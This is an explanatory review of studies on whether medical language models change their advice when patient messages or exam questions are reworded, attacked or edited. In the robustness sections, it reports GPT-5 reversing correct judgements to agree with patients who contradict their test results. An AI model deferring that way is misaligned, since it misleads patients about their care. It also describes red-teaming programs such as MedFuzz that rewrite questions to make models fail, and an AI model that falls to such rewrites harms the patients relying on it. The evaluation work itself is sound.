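| Change to the message | MANAGE | VISIT | RESOURCE |
|---|---|---|---|
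| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Every increase except the smallest was statistically significant. The results for capitals and lower case are the hardest to justify, because those changes can't change any medical facts. The typing errors are less realistic, because a program inserted or replaced letters at random in 3% of positions, about one error every six words, and produced phrases such as "the pastV feWw days".

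### Which way the advice moved

The study also separately counted flips towards less care, such as from "come in" to "no need to come in". Compared with repeating the original message, these rose by an average of 4.6 points for MANAGE and 3.8 for VISIT. In cases with a clinician's answer for comparison, wrong reductions in care rose by 4.1 points for MANAGE and 2.7 for VISIT.

Zewe's MIT News article, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reports a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to self-manage, but in the paper that range describes flips in both directions. With a colourful tone, for example, MANAGE flips rose by 12.9 points, of which 6.5 were towards self-management. If both rates are shares of all cases, as the paper's definitions imply, the other 6.4 points were away from it, so the share of patients told to manage at home hardly changed, even though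 many got different advice.

The same subtraction works for the averages, because flips in the two directions should be equally common when a message is only repeated, so the baseline cancels out. The net rise in advice to self-manage was between zero and 2 points, depending on whether one uses the paper's printed averages or recalculates them from the nine changes. For VISIT, flips towards less care rose by more than flips overall, so flips towards a visit became rarer. The share of patients told to come in fell by 4 to 5 points on average, and fell for all nine changes. The VISIT results are therefore better evidence than the MANAGE results that altered messages led to less care.

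Accuracy on these messages didn't change overall, so other answers must have improved enough to make up for the wrong reductions in care.

Gourabathina and colleagues caution that they aimed to show that answers change, not that any particular change will reliably occur. The baseline also covers only the original messages, not the rewritten ones, so some of the extra changes in answers could be due to chance.

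A check at temperature zero doesn't help much. The text reports that 24% of recommendations changed, against an assumed baseline of zero, but the accompanying table lists 24% as the baseline. Relative to that 24%, most of the increases are below 2 percentage points.

The study also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style and skin cases, and here accuracy did fall, by 5 to 9 points depending on the change and the format. The average fall was 7.5 points when a model read the written case and 7.6 when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns. Conversation therefore made almost no difference, although the paper and Zewe both conclude that it makes the problem worse. The effect on accuracy was probably larger in diagnosis because the models had to name a disease instead of answering yes or no.

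### Gaps between women and men

For most of the nine changes, VISIT advice flipped more often for women than for men, and women were more often wrongly told that they didn't need to come in. MANAGE advice was often less stable for men, even before any change, but women were still more often wrongly told to manage at home. After the program added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

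These comparisons are between women and men who had different illnesses and wrote different messages, and some cases are less clear-cut than others. Differences between the cases could produce a gap in flip rates even if gender had no effect on the models' recommendations.

The researchers also removed the signs of gender and asked each model to guess whether the patient was male or female. They found similar gaps between the guessed groups and concluded that a model's perception of gender affects its advice. But even the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time, so the guessed groups had little to do with the patients' real gender. The guesses may instead have depended on the illness. GPT-4 did not recommend urgent action for any cancer patient it guessed was female. If a model tends to guess "female" when a case seems mild, the two groups will get different advice for medical reasons.

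Swapping the gender within each case gives a better test, and *Sense and Sensitivity* reports the results separately for originally female and originally male patients. On VISIT, MedGemma-27B was 8.5 points less accurate for the originally female patients. After the swap, when these patients were described as men and the others as women, it was still 5.5 points less accurate for the originally female patients. The gap should have reversed if the word "female" had caused it, so the cases themselves are a likelier cause.

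For GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the swap moved the gap by 2 to 3 points in favour of the patients now described as men. A bias against women would be expected to move the gap in this direction, but both changes are within the margin of error. It therefore remains plausible but unproven that altered wording harms women more than men. The two studies' results don't directly contradict each other, because the first measured flips and the later one measured accuracy.

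### Medical students and models reading the same cases

If people also change their advice when a message sounds frightened, it is harder to call the same change a fault in a model. The group's second study, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, therefore gave the same cases to people and to four models. Gourabathina and colleagues used 100 patient messages in five versions (original, gender swapped, gender removed, uncertain and colourful) and 100 exam-style cases in three formats, for a total of 800 texts. Three people answered the three questions for each text, and nobody saw two versions of the same case. These readers were 36 medical students, nearly a third of them in their first or second year, although the paper calls them clinicians.

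The paper concludes that models are more sensitive than people to gender and style. This rests on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the rewritten one:

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\, \log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the yes-or-no answers to the original and rewritten versions, respectively. The students' values were significantly higher than the models' for nearly all questions and changes, which the researchers take to mean that the students' decisions were more stable.

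Lower mutual information doesn't necessarily mean less stable recommendations, because mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose a model recommends tests for 98 of 100 patients and gives every patient the same answer after the descriptions are rewritten. Its flip rate is 0%, but its mutual information is only 0.14 bits because nearly all its answers are the same. Now suppose a group of students recommends tests for 50 of the 100 patients and then changes 20 answers, ten in each direction. Their flip rate is 20%, yet their mutual information is 0.28 bits, twice the model's.

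The models in the study were close to the first case. They recommended a test or referral for nearly all the cancer patients, and all except Palmyra-Med told almost none of them to manage at home. The researchers chose mutual information because the models' answers were so lopsided, but mutual information is most misleading when answers are lopsided, so flip rates would have answered the question better.

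Other results in the same study suggest that the students reacted strongly to tone. The majority of the students and the majority of the models agreed about self-management in 38% of cases on the original cancer messages, and in 94% on the colourful versions. The majority answer of either the students or the models must therefore have changed in at least 28 of the 50 cases. Most of the models had already advised almost nobody to stay at home on the original messages, so the students must account for most of the change.

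The changes in the answers may have been justified, because the colourful and uncertain rewrites change what the patient reports and asks for. In one original message, a woman on chemotherapy says that she felt lightheaded and almost passed out, and asks what she can do to feel better. In the colourful version, she is "totally freaked out" and asks whether she should go to the emergency room. In the uncertain version, she is no longer sure that she almost passed out, and she suggests low blood pressure as the cause. These rewrites also made the messages 45% to 62% longer on average.

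### When the format changes

The researchers used the exam-style cases to test changes in format instead. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient to turn each case into a conversation, then summarised what the patient had said. The researchers did measure flip rates for these versions. The students changed their advice on self-management and on tests about 20% more than the models did. When they read summaries, they advised self-management over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often than for the original cases.

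Whereas the same model answers every version, different students read each one, and they agreed only moderately with one another. Some of the students' flips therefore reflect disagreement between students. But random disagreement wouldn't move their advice so far in one direction, so the format must also have had an effect.

The new formats also changed the facts, so the comparison is not an invariance test. One case describes a 45-year-old man with an itchy rash on his face. The conversation and summary leave out his age and sex, and they add that he has no known allergies, which the original never mentions. It is also unclear whether the models' steadier answers are a strength, because a model that recommends tests for nearly everyone will rarely change its answer, whatever the summary leaves out.

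Text-overlap scores did not reveal this shift. The 100 summaries had an average ROUGE-1 of 0.39 against the original cases, and the paper describes their quality as good by most metrics. Summaries with a higher ROUGE-1 were slightly less likely to lead students to advise a visit (a correlation of −0.24). Because that correlation is with the advice itself rather than with a change in advice, it can't show which summaries changed what students recommended.

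How the researchers asked the questions also mattered. At temperature zero, putting all three questions in one prompt instead of three separate ones changed 11% to 21% of the answers, depending on the model and the question. Telling the model it was an oncologist instead of a physician changed 2% to 16% of its answers about the cancer patients. The researchers call these outputs largely similar, but many of the differences are as large as the effects of tone and gender in the first study.

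### Physicians as the yardstick

*Sense and Sensitivity* improves on the earlier work in several ways. GPT-4o made the rewrites under tighter instructions, which allowed at most one or two added words of emphasis or doubt per sentence. The benchmark has 6,232 scenarios, each a version of one of 1,954 cases. Ten practising physicians with an average of 12 years' experience read 2,454 of the scenarios and gave 7,356 sets of answers. Five models, none among today's leading ones, answered each scenario three times, at a low temperature or with random sampling turned off. The majority answer counted.

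The correct answer for each case is the majority answer of the three physicians who read the original version. GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases and individual physicians on 90.5%. Always giving the more common answer would score about 84% to 86%, only about 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points below the physicians.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points under colourful tone. Only the Reddit and cancer messages have versions with a different tone, so the drop is measured from its accuracy on those two groups, not from 91.7%. The table compares each reader's accuracy on the same two groups, calculated from the study's separate results and weighted by the number of cases.

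| Reader | Original | Colourful tone | Uncertain tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 89% | 84% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | 82% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87% | 71% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 76% | 63% | 62% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74% | 70% | 73% |

Physicians lost about 5 points when the tone was colourful, the same as Llama. This seems to contradict Zewe, who had reported from the group's follow-up work that such changes don't affect human clinicians' accuracy, but the loss may be due to how the study sets the correct answer.

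A physician who read the original message helped to choose the correct answer. When three people answer yes or no, either all three match the majority or two of them do, so their average score can't fall below 67%. Three people tossing coins would all agree a quarter of the time, and would score

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 75\%$$

The physicians who read the rewritten message had no vote on the correct answer. If they also answered by coin toss, they would score 50%, and the rewrite would appear to lower accuracy by 25 points even though it had no effect.

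Physicians agree with each other far more often than coin flips do, so the effect is smaller for them. If each physician independently gives the answer most physicians would give with probability *p*, those who set the correct answer have an expected score of 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.87, they would score 89%, while new readers of the same, unaltered message would score 84%. This five-point gap matches the fall that the study found under colourful tone, so the physicians may not have reacted to the tone at all. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study also reports 92.7% agreement among physicians on the original cases, which is hard to reconcile with their accuracy.

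The models' answers weren't used to decide the correct answer for any version, so their losses don't have this problem. GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek had clearly larger losses than physicians under both tones. Llama's loss was similar to the physicians' under colourful tone and larger under uncertain tone.

### Cases where the physicians' advice stayed the same

Some of the models' losses in accuracy could still be reasonable reactions to a change in meaning. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. The table shows the change in accuracy on those cases, in percentage points. The averages for gender and tone are calculated from the study's detailed results.

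| Reader | Gender changes | Tone changes | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.1 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.0 | −4.9 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −1.8 | −5.4 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −10.4 | −15.5 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.9 | −13.6 | −14.2 |

The researchers kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer did not change after the rewrite, so the physicians' +0.8 isn't evidence that they are stable. On those cases, the majority is right by definition, both before and after the rewrite. If the researchers had kept only the cases in which GPT-4o gave the same answer twice, GPT-4o's change would be zero.

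The cases that the researchers removed are more informative about physicians. The physicians' majority answer changed in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewrite, and most often on whether the patient could manage at home. Different physicians usually read the two versions, so some of these changes would have happened with identical messages. No second panel read the originals to measure how often that happens, so the study can't show how sensitive physicians are to tone or gender.

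The models' own drops in accuracy are much better evidence, because each model is compared with itself on the same cases, and the researchers chose those cases by the physicians' answers, not the model's. Two panels also supported the same correct answer. On VISIT under uncertain tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 86.6%, a net loss of 19 correct answers in 202 cases. Its average loss under colourful tone was 5.4 points, about half of the original 10.1, so some of the original loss came from cases in which physicians also gave different advice.

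One patient with cancer reports a week of difficult, painful swallowing. The uncertain version calls it "some difficulty" and asks whether it is "likely" a side effect of treatment. Physicians wanted her to come in and have a test or referral in both versions, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations for the uncertain version. In another case, a person has stomach pain after a somewhat spicy lunch. Physicians saw no need for tests in either version. All five models agreed on the original message but recommended a test or other resource for the uncertain one.

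But two messages can differ in meaning even when the majority answer stays the same. "Some difficulty" swallowing may be milder than "difficulty", and a yes-or-no answer can't show whether a physician would see the patient a little less urgently. The study lists this among its limitations.

DeepSeek's results need a different explanation. Its VISIT accuracy was 82.8% on all the original cases, but 59.6% with gender swapped, 59.5% with gender removed, 61.8% with a colourful tone and 59.0% with an uncertain tone. Changing "he" to "she" seems unlikely to reduce accuracy as much as making the whole message hesitant. The cause may be something common to all four versions, such as the way GPT-4o rewrites text or a difference in how the researchers ran the test. Qwen also lost over 10 points on VISIT with every kind of rewrite. Having GPT-4o copy each message unchanged, and then testing the copies,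 would help separate these causes.

The direction of the changes also differs between studies. In *The Medium is the Message*, altered messages led models to recommend less care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting the messages often made this worse. The difference could come from the models tested or from how decisions were collected, since the first study extracted them from free-text replies and the later one used direct yes-or-no questions. A hospital can't predict from these results whether a model will become more or less cautious when a patient sounds unsure.

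## Why do studies disagree on how fragile the models are?

Most of the rewording tests described so far changed only a minority of decisions. Two papers from 2026 report more extreme results, in opposite directions. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, Nature Health) reports that models failed a stress test on 94% of the exam questions they had first answered correctly. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, JMIR AI) reports that adding errors to the text left scores stable or improved in 151 of 270 comparisons, including 38 in which they improved.

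Both results can be correct because the teams differed in how they looked for failures, what they changed, what they counted as a failure and which models they tested.

### The two designs

The stress test in the preprint *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) starts from MedQA exam questions. For each of 16 models, the researchers took 100 questions that the model had answered correctly. An attacking program, run by OpenAI's o3, altered each question and read the model's new answer. It kept trying different alterations until the model answered wrongly or five rounds had passed.

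The program could make any of six kinds of change, including adding irrelevant stories, misleading opinions or extra answer options, and reversing what the question asked. Every altered question also included a note that more than one option could be correct. The failure rate averaged 98% for open models and 87% for proprietary ones. The most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions.

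Joshi and colleagues tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a much smaller and older model trained on medical text. They added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike ("heal" and "heel"), or deleted words, each at three levels of severity. They did not search for changes that would make a model fail. They compared a model's average score on about 1,000 altered texts with its score on the originals, and counted the score as stable if it fell by less than 5% of its original value.

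The 270 comparisons come from only 72 separate runs, because the paper counts each classification run four times (as accuracy, recall, precision and F1) and each question-answering run three times (as BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore). A second table seems to count each run once. In that table, the score was stable or better in 40 of the 72 runs, which is again 56%, but it improved in only five (7%), compared with 14% in the headline count. Even in this reassuring study, the score fell by 5% or more in 44% of cases by either count.

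### The worst change or an ordinary one

Suppose each altered version of a question has a probability *p* of making the model fail, independently of the others. A researcher who tries one version sees a failure rate of *p*. A researcher who tries *k* versions and counts the question as failed if any of them succeeds will see

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.1 and ten versions, the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The same model therefore has a failure rate of 10% in an average-case test and 65% in a worst-case test. This also explains the gap between flip rate and worst-case instability in the earlier test of reworded exam questions.

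Repeated attempts also accumulate chance errors, just as repeated runs of an identical question do. Pan and colleagues limited these errors by setting the temperature to zero for every model except o3, which has no such setting. But they ran each prompt only once, so they have no baseline for how much a model's answers vary when the input stays the same.

In practice attempts are not independent, because some questions are much easier to break than others. Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz* (2024) shows how much this matters. GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote MedQA questions to mislead another model, mostly by adding details about the patient that appeal to stereotypes. GPT-4 was told not to change the right answer. The table gives accuracy in percent after each attempt. The last column gives the calculated accuracy after four attempts if each had broken the same share of the remaining correct answers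 as the first.

| Model | Original | 1 attempt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4, if all worked like the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 69.1 | 62.2 | 45.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 87.3 | 77.4 | 70.6 | 68.6 | 66.2 | 53.9 |
| BioMistral-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 54.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.2 | 48.5 | 41.2 | 36.8 | 33.0 | 20.9 |

Four attempts did far more damage than one, but less than the formula predicts, because the first attempt breaks many of the fragile questions and the remaining ones are harder to break.

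Repetition alone can't explain the 94%. Five equally effective, independent attempts would each have to succeed 43% of the time to reach that figure. The meaning-preserving rewrites in the earlier exam study changed only 7% to 17% of answers, so Pan and colleagues' individual changes must have been much more disruptive than ordinary rewording.

Their second experiment supports this, because it allowed only one change per case. It used 192 cases from HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions with scoring criteria written by physicians, such as whether the reply refers the patient to an emergency department. The six best models failed in 76% of cases on average. But the attacking program first picked a criterion that the model had met and then designed a change to make the model fail it. Even the best model had scored only 42% on the original cases, so it may have met some criteria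 by luck and might have failed them after a harmless rewording too.

The two 2026 papers also count gains and losses differently. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 60 losses and 50 gains nearly cancelled out, so Joshi and colleagues would call the accuracy stable. Pan and colleagues start only from correct answers, so they would ignore the gains and report that 60 of 850, or 7%, had failed.

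One good reason to look at the worst case is that a single bad answer can harm a patient, even if the model does well on average. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats the variance and the lowest scores as the main signs of clinical risk. (Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.) Searching for the worst case is also an efficient way to find faults that developers can fix.

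A model's lowest score tends to drop as testers try more scenarios, and it doesn't show how many patients would be affected. If a certain wording makes a model miss an emergency, a worst-case search gives the same result whether that wording appears in one message in 10,000, which would cause about 100 misses in a million messages, or no patient ever writes that way.

### Changes to the wording and changes to the task

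Some of the stress test's changes make the question harder. When the program reverses a question, for example by asking which treatments are *not* the best, the model has to list every wrong option, and Pan and colleagues mark an incomplete list as wrong. A model with an independent 90% chance of judging each of five options correctly would get the whole list right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so it would fail 41% of these questions even if the wording had no effect on it. Reversal had the highest average failure rate of all the changes, at 60%.

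Pan and colleagues rank their changes to the questions by how likely each is to occur in a clinic, and they put reversal in the lowest group. They argue that reversal still tests whether a model understands the medicine. That is reasonable, but a model could also fail because the format is unfamiliar. Two physicians checked samples of the altered questions and judged 96% of the reversed ones valid, but only 86% of those with extra options. Some apparent failures on the questions with extra options may therefore be defensible answers to ambiguous questions.

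Studies that make both kinds of change to the same cases find that misleading content harms performance more than rewording does. In Zhao and Yang's tests, false health claims lowered the open models' accuracy by an average of 6.8 percentage points, while the switch to everyday words lowered it by 1.8.

Pan and colleagues found a larger gap in a separate test of bias, with 415 short clinical scenarios. Adding one sentence that favoured a different choice, such as a senior doctor's opinion, changed the models' answers 81% of the time. Changing the patient's identity, emotional tone or style of language each changed about 24% of answers. The 24% is partly a worst-case figure, because the program picked whichever identity or style it predicted would have the most effect. Not all of the 81% is a fault, because the scenarios deliberately contain little clinical information and have no agreed right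 answer, so a human doctor might also give weight to a senior colleague's view.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) made one change to each case, without searching for the worst possible change. They used 40 cases for each kind of change and counted how often a correct judgement became wrong. On cases about clinical priority, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max each reversed about 5% of their correct judgements, which is two cases.

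In another set, the patient contradicted the medical findings, for example by denying any drinking when blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol. GPT-5 reversed 27% of its correct judgements, Qwen3-Max 15%, Gemini 3 Pro 10% and DeepSeek 6%. A reader could therefore cite the same paper to call GPT-5 either 5% or 27% fragile. Shen and colleagues suggest that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it defer to the patient, but they didn't test this, and the 27% comes from only nine cases. Real patients do contradict their test results, so this is a more useful warning than a failure on a reversed exam question.

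### What counts as a failure

The models in the JMIR AI study labelled the sentiment of tweets, sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and answered questions about medical notes. None of these tasks involves a decision about a patient. The answers about notes were graded with text-overlap scores, which can stay high even when an answer reverses a finding. Those answers make up a fifth of the 270 comparisons but half of the 38 improvements.

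A model can also score better because it lost information. One abstract in the study is about gallbladder cancer, and the answer key lists it under digestive diseases. The model classified the original under tumours, which was marked wrong. When the researchers garbled words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", it chose digestive diseases and was marked right, though a doctor would probably not consider that an improvement.

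The type of error mattered as well. The score fell by at least 5% in seven of the 24 runs with sound-alike words, nine of the 24 with typing errors and 16 of the 24 with deleted words. At the highest level of deletion, the researchers aimed to remove half of the words. That probably removed facts too, so we should not expect a model to give the same answer.

### "None of the other answers"

One of the stress test's six changes replaces the correct option with a statement that none of the options is correct. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a research letter in JAMA Network Open, tested this change alone. The researchers altered 100 MedQA questions, and a clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was now correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions.

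| Model | Original accuracy | Altered accuracy | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same, and that a drop in score suggests pattern matching. The results do show that a high exam score depends partly on seeing the right answer in the list. This matters in practice because a doctor may ask a model to choose among three diagnoses when all three are wrong. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops in score.

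The inference about reasoning is weaker because the altered question is a different task. It requires a model to decide that every remaining option is bad enough to reject, whereas the original only requires it to pick the best option.

People also score lower when the correct answer is "none of the above". *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which this change lowered students' average score from 61% to 42%. That is a relative fall of 32%, compared with 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 43% for GPT-4o in Bedi and colleagues' test. The questions were different, so the figures can't rank students against models, but the students' lower score doesn't show that they couldn't reason. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar result outside medicine. Small changes to causal reasoning problems often caused errors in both the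 142 people and the 46 models tested.

Models may also avoid the "none" option. *None of the Others* (2025), which introduced the general technique, reports falls in accuracy of 10% to 92.5% and attributes them to memorisation. But memorisation alone wouldn't explain why some models scored below random guessing, because a model that couldn't recall the answer would choose "none" about as often as any other option. The paper suggests that models may have learned that this option is rarely correct.

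Tam and colleagues' training experiment fits that explanation. They trained a small Llama model on general-knowledge questions that included "none of the above". Its accuracy when that option was correct rose from 28.5% to as much as 57.7%, while its accuracy on standard questions stayed at about 63%. The model had become more likely to choose "none" and had probably not learned many new facts. It sometimes chose "none" wrongly, and its accuracy when "none" was a wrong option fell from 64% to 55%.

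A fairer test of medical reasoning would also ask each question without any options. If a model gives the original correct answer there but does not choose "none" in the multiple-choice version, the error comes from the question format rather than its medical reasoning.

### How often the tests resemble routine use

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies from January 2023 to September 2025. Two physicians judged whether each study tested models with questions that a clinician might plausibly ask in routine work. They rated only 11 studies (33%) as plausible, three as mixed and 19 as implausible. Fifteen of the implausible studies were rated that way mainly because their questions were meant to deceive the model, an intent that would not arise in real care. Of all 33 studies, 19 reported involving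 experts, and only eight of those were rated plausible.

In their review, Chang and colleagues put both *MedFuzz* and Pan and colleagues' stress test in the implausible group. They consider such tests essential for finding technical faults, but conclude that the current evidence isn't enough to determine how models would perform in clinical software. They don't conclude that the models are unsafe.

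The one-third figure is rough because each study got a single label, based on what clinicians might ask. *The MedPerturb Dataset* counts as implausible because its researchers swapped patients' gender, but it also contains anxious and hesitant messages like those patients write. The review also lists no expert involvement for Pan and colleagues, but the later version of their paper describes checks by physicians.

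Gentle changes aren't necessarily realistic either. Joshi and colleagues generated their errors by computer and list this as a limitation. To estimate how often patients would get different advice, researchers would need to collect the ways real patients and doctors describe the same problem and weight each by how common it is.

### Which models the evidence covers

Studies may disagree partly because they test models of different ages. Medical papers often appear a year or more after the models they test, and some researchers choose old models even for new work. For example, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, and ClinicalBERT, which is older.

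| Study | Appeared | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| *MedFuzz* | 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and four medical models |
| Bedi and colleagues | August 2025 | GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and three others |
| Joshi and colleagues | February 2026 | A GPT model, Llama, BlueBERT |
| Alkaeed | June 2026 | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models |
| Shen and colleagues | June 2026 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and four Qwen models |
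| Pan and colleagues | July 2026 | 16 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| *Sense and Sensitivity* | September 2026 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and two others |

Newer models seem more robust to some changes but not all. In Shen and colleagues' cases about clinical priority, GPT-5 reversed 5% of its correct judgements and the much smaller Qwen3-8B reversed 21%. When patients contradicted the findings, each model reversed 27%.

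Nobody seems to have published clinical flip rates for the leading models of late 2026. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) comes closest. It tests the robustness of agents that work with health records, and it includes GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *TeleMedBench* (2026) includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but it scores how they handle simulated online consultations, not whether their advice stays the same when the wording changes.

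*KlinikeBench* (2026) is one reason not to assume that the newest models have solved the problem. It counts a case as a success only if the model makes the correct diagnosis, takes all the necessary clinical actions and asks every essential question. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 24.3% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.8%. These figures don't measure flip rates, but they are low enough that the care a patient is offered could vary a lot.

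## Do recommendations change when the patient's facts change?

A model can get a flip rate of zero by giving every patient the same answer. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll et al., 2025) asked eight models to predict which of 1,001 intensive-care patients would die in hospital. In one version of the test, the models saw only a short summary of age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs, and the researchers changed one vital sign at a time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 93%, and the lowest flip rate, 1.6%. But about 93% of the patients survived, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would have the same accuracy and a flip rate of zero. GPT-OSS-120B seems to have done almost exactly that, since its F1 of 0.48 is also the macro-F1 of such a program.

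A low flip rate is a good sign when only the wording has changed, but here the facts had changed, sometimes from a normal heart rate to a dangerous one. A researcher needs a directional test to find out whether a model uses such facts.

### Editing the files of cancer patients

Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, built a directional test from 224 tumour-board cases, each with a patient file that typically runs to about 80,000 characters. The test uses 12 edits of five kinds:

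- changing a biomarker (a measurable feature of the tumour that guides the choice of drugs)
- adding a record that the cancer grew despite an earlier treatment
- deleting mentions of a biomarker
- adding or deleting an operation
- changing the stage of the cancer

Before running any model, Turk wrote down which patients each edit applies to, how the text changes, how the recommendations should change and how to score the result. This prevents a researcher from choosing the expected change after seeing the answers. One biomarker edit concerns HER2, a protein that some breast and stomach cancers produce in excess and that drugs such as trastuzumab target.

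| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Patients | Breast or stomach cancer, with "HER2-positive" or "HER2+" in the file |
| Edit | Replace those words with "HER2-negative" |
| Expected change | Drop trastuzumab, T-DXd, pertuzumab and tucatinib |
| Score of 1 | The model drops all HER2-targeted drugs |
| Score of 0.5 | It drops some of them, or expresses doubt only in its explanation |
| Score of 0 | It still recommends the same HER2-targeted drugs |

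Each model reads the original file and the edited file in separate runs and recommends treatments for both. A model judge compares the two sets of recommendations and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average of these scores over 789 edited files.

The edit doesn't change a laboratory result written as "HER2 3+", or a medicine list that already includes trastuzumab, so the edited file may contradict itself. The expected change is also too strict for some patients, because US regulators have approved T-DXd for certain breast cancers with low HER2 levels, which doctors have traditionally classed as HER2-negative. Turk wrote the rules without independent review by an oncologist and lists this as a limitation.

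### Agreement with experts and response to edits

Turk compares the results with an existing measure, the Consensus Match Score, which grades a model's recommendations for the original file against a list that oncologists agreed on:

$$\text{CMS} = 0.6\,R_{\text{strong}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{tacit}} + 0.15\,(1 - V_{\text{refusal}}) + 0.05\,P_{\text{extra}}$$

*R* is recall, the share of the experts' treatments that the model also recommends. It is calculated separately for treatments with clear agreement (strong) and with unspoken agreement (tacit). *V* is the rate at which the model recommends treatments that the experts rejected, and *P* is a model judge's rating of how plausible any additional treatments are. Suppose a model recommends three of four strongly agreed treatments, one of two tacitly agreed ones, and none that the experts rejected, and its plausibility rating is 0.8. Its score is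 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.04, or 0.74.

This measure doesn't use the edited file. If nearly all the pancreatic cancer patients in a test set should get the same drugs, a model that recommends those drugs to all of them will score well even if it ignores the rest of their files.

The table gives both scores for six models, then the Causal Sensitivity Score for each kind of edit except changes of stage, which applied to only five files.

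| Model | Consensus Match | Causal Sensitivity | Biomarker changed | Earlier treatment failed | Biomarker deleted | Surgery changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 | 0.504 | 0.779 | 0.406 | 0.082 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 | 0.523 | 0.770 | 0.316 | 0.119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 0.415 | 0.766 | 0.269 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 0.326 | 0.582 | 0.394 | 0.039 |
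| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.294 | 0.142 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.496 | 0.868 | 0.225 | 0.172 |

Grok 4.20 agreed least with the experts but responded best to the edits, while GPT-5.4 ranked fourth for agreement and last for its response to the edits. Turk concludes that the two scores rank the models in nearly opposite orders. The Spearman correlation between the rankings is −0.49, but six models are too few to establish an inverse relationship. If the scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur 36% of the time (*p* = 0.36). Turk acknowledges this and treats the pattern as descriptive.

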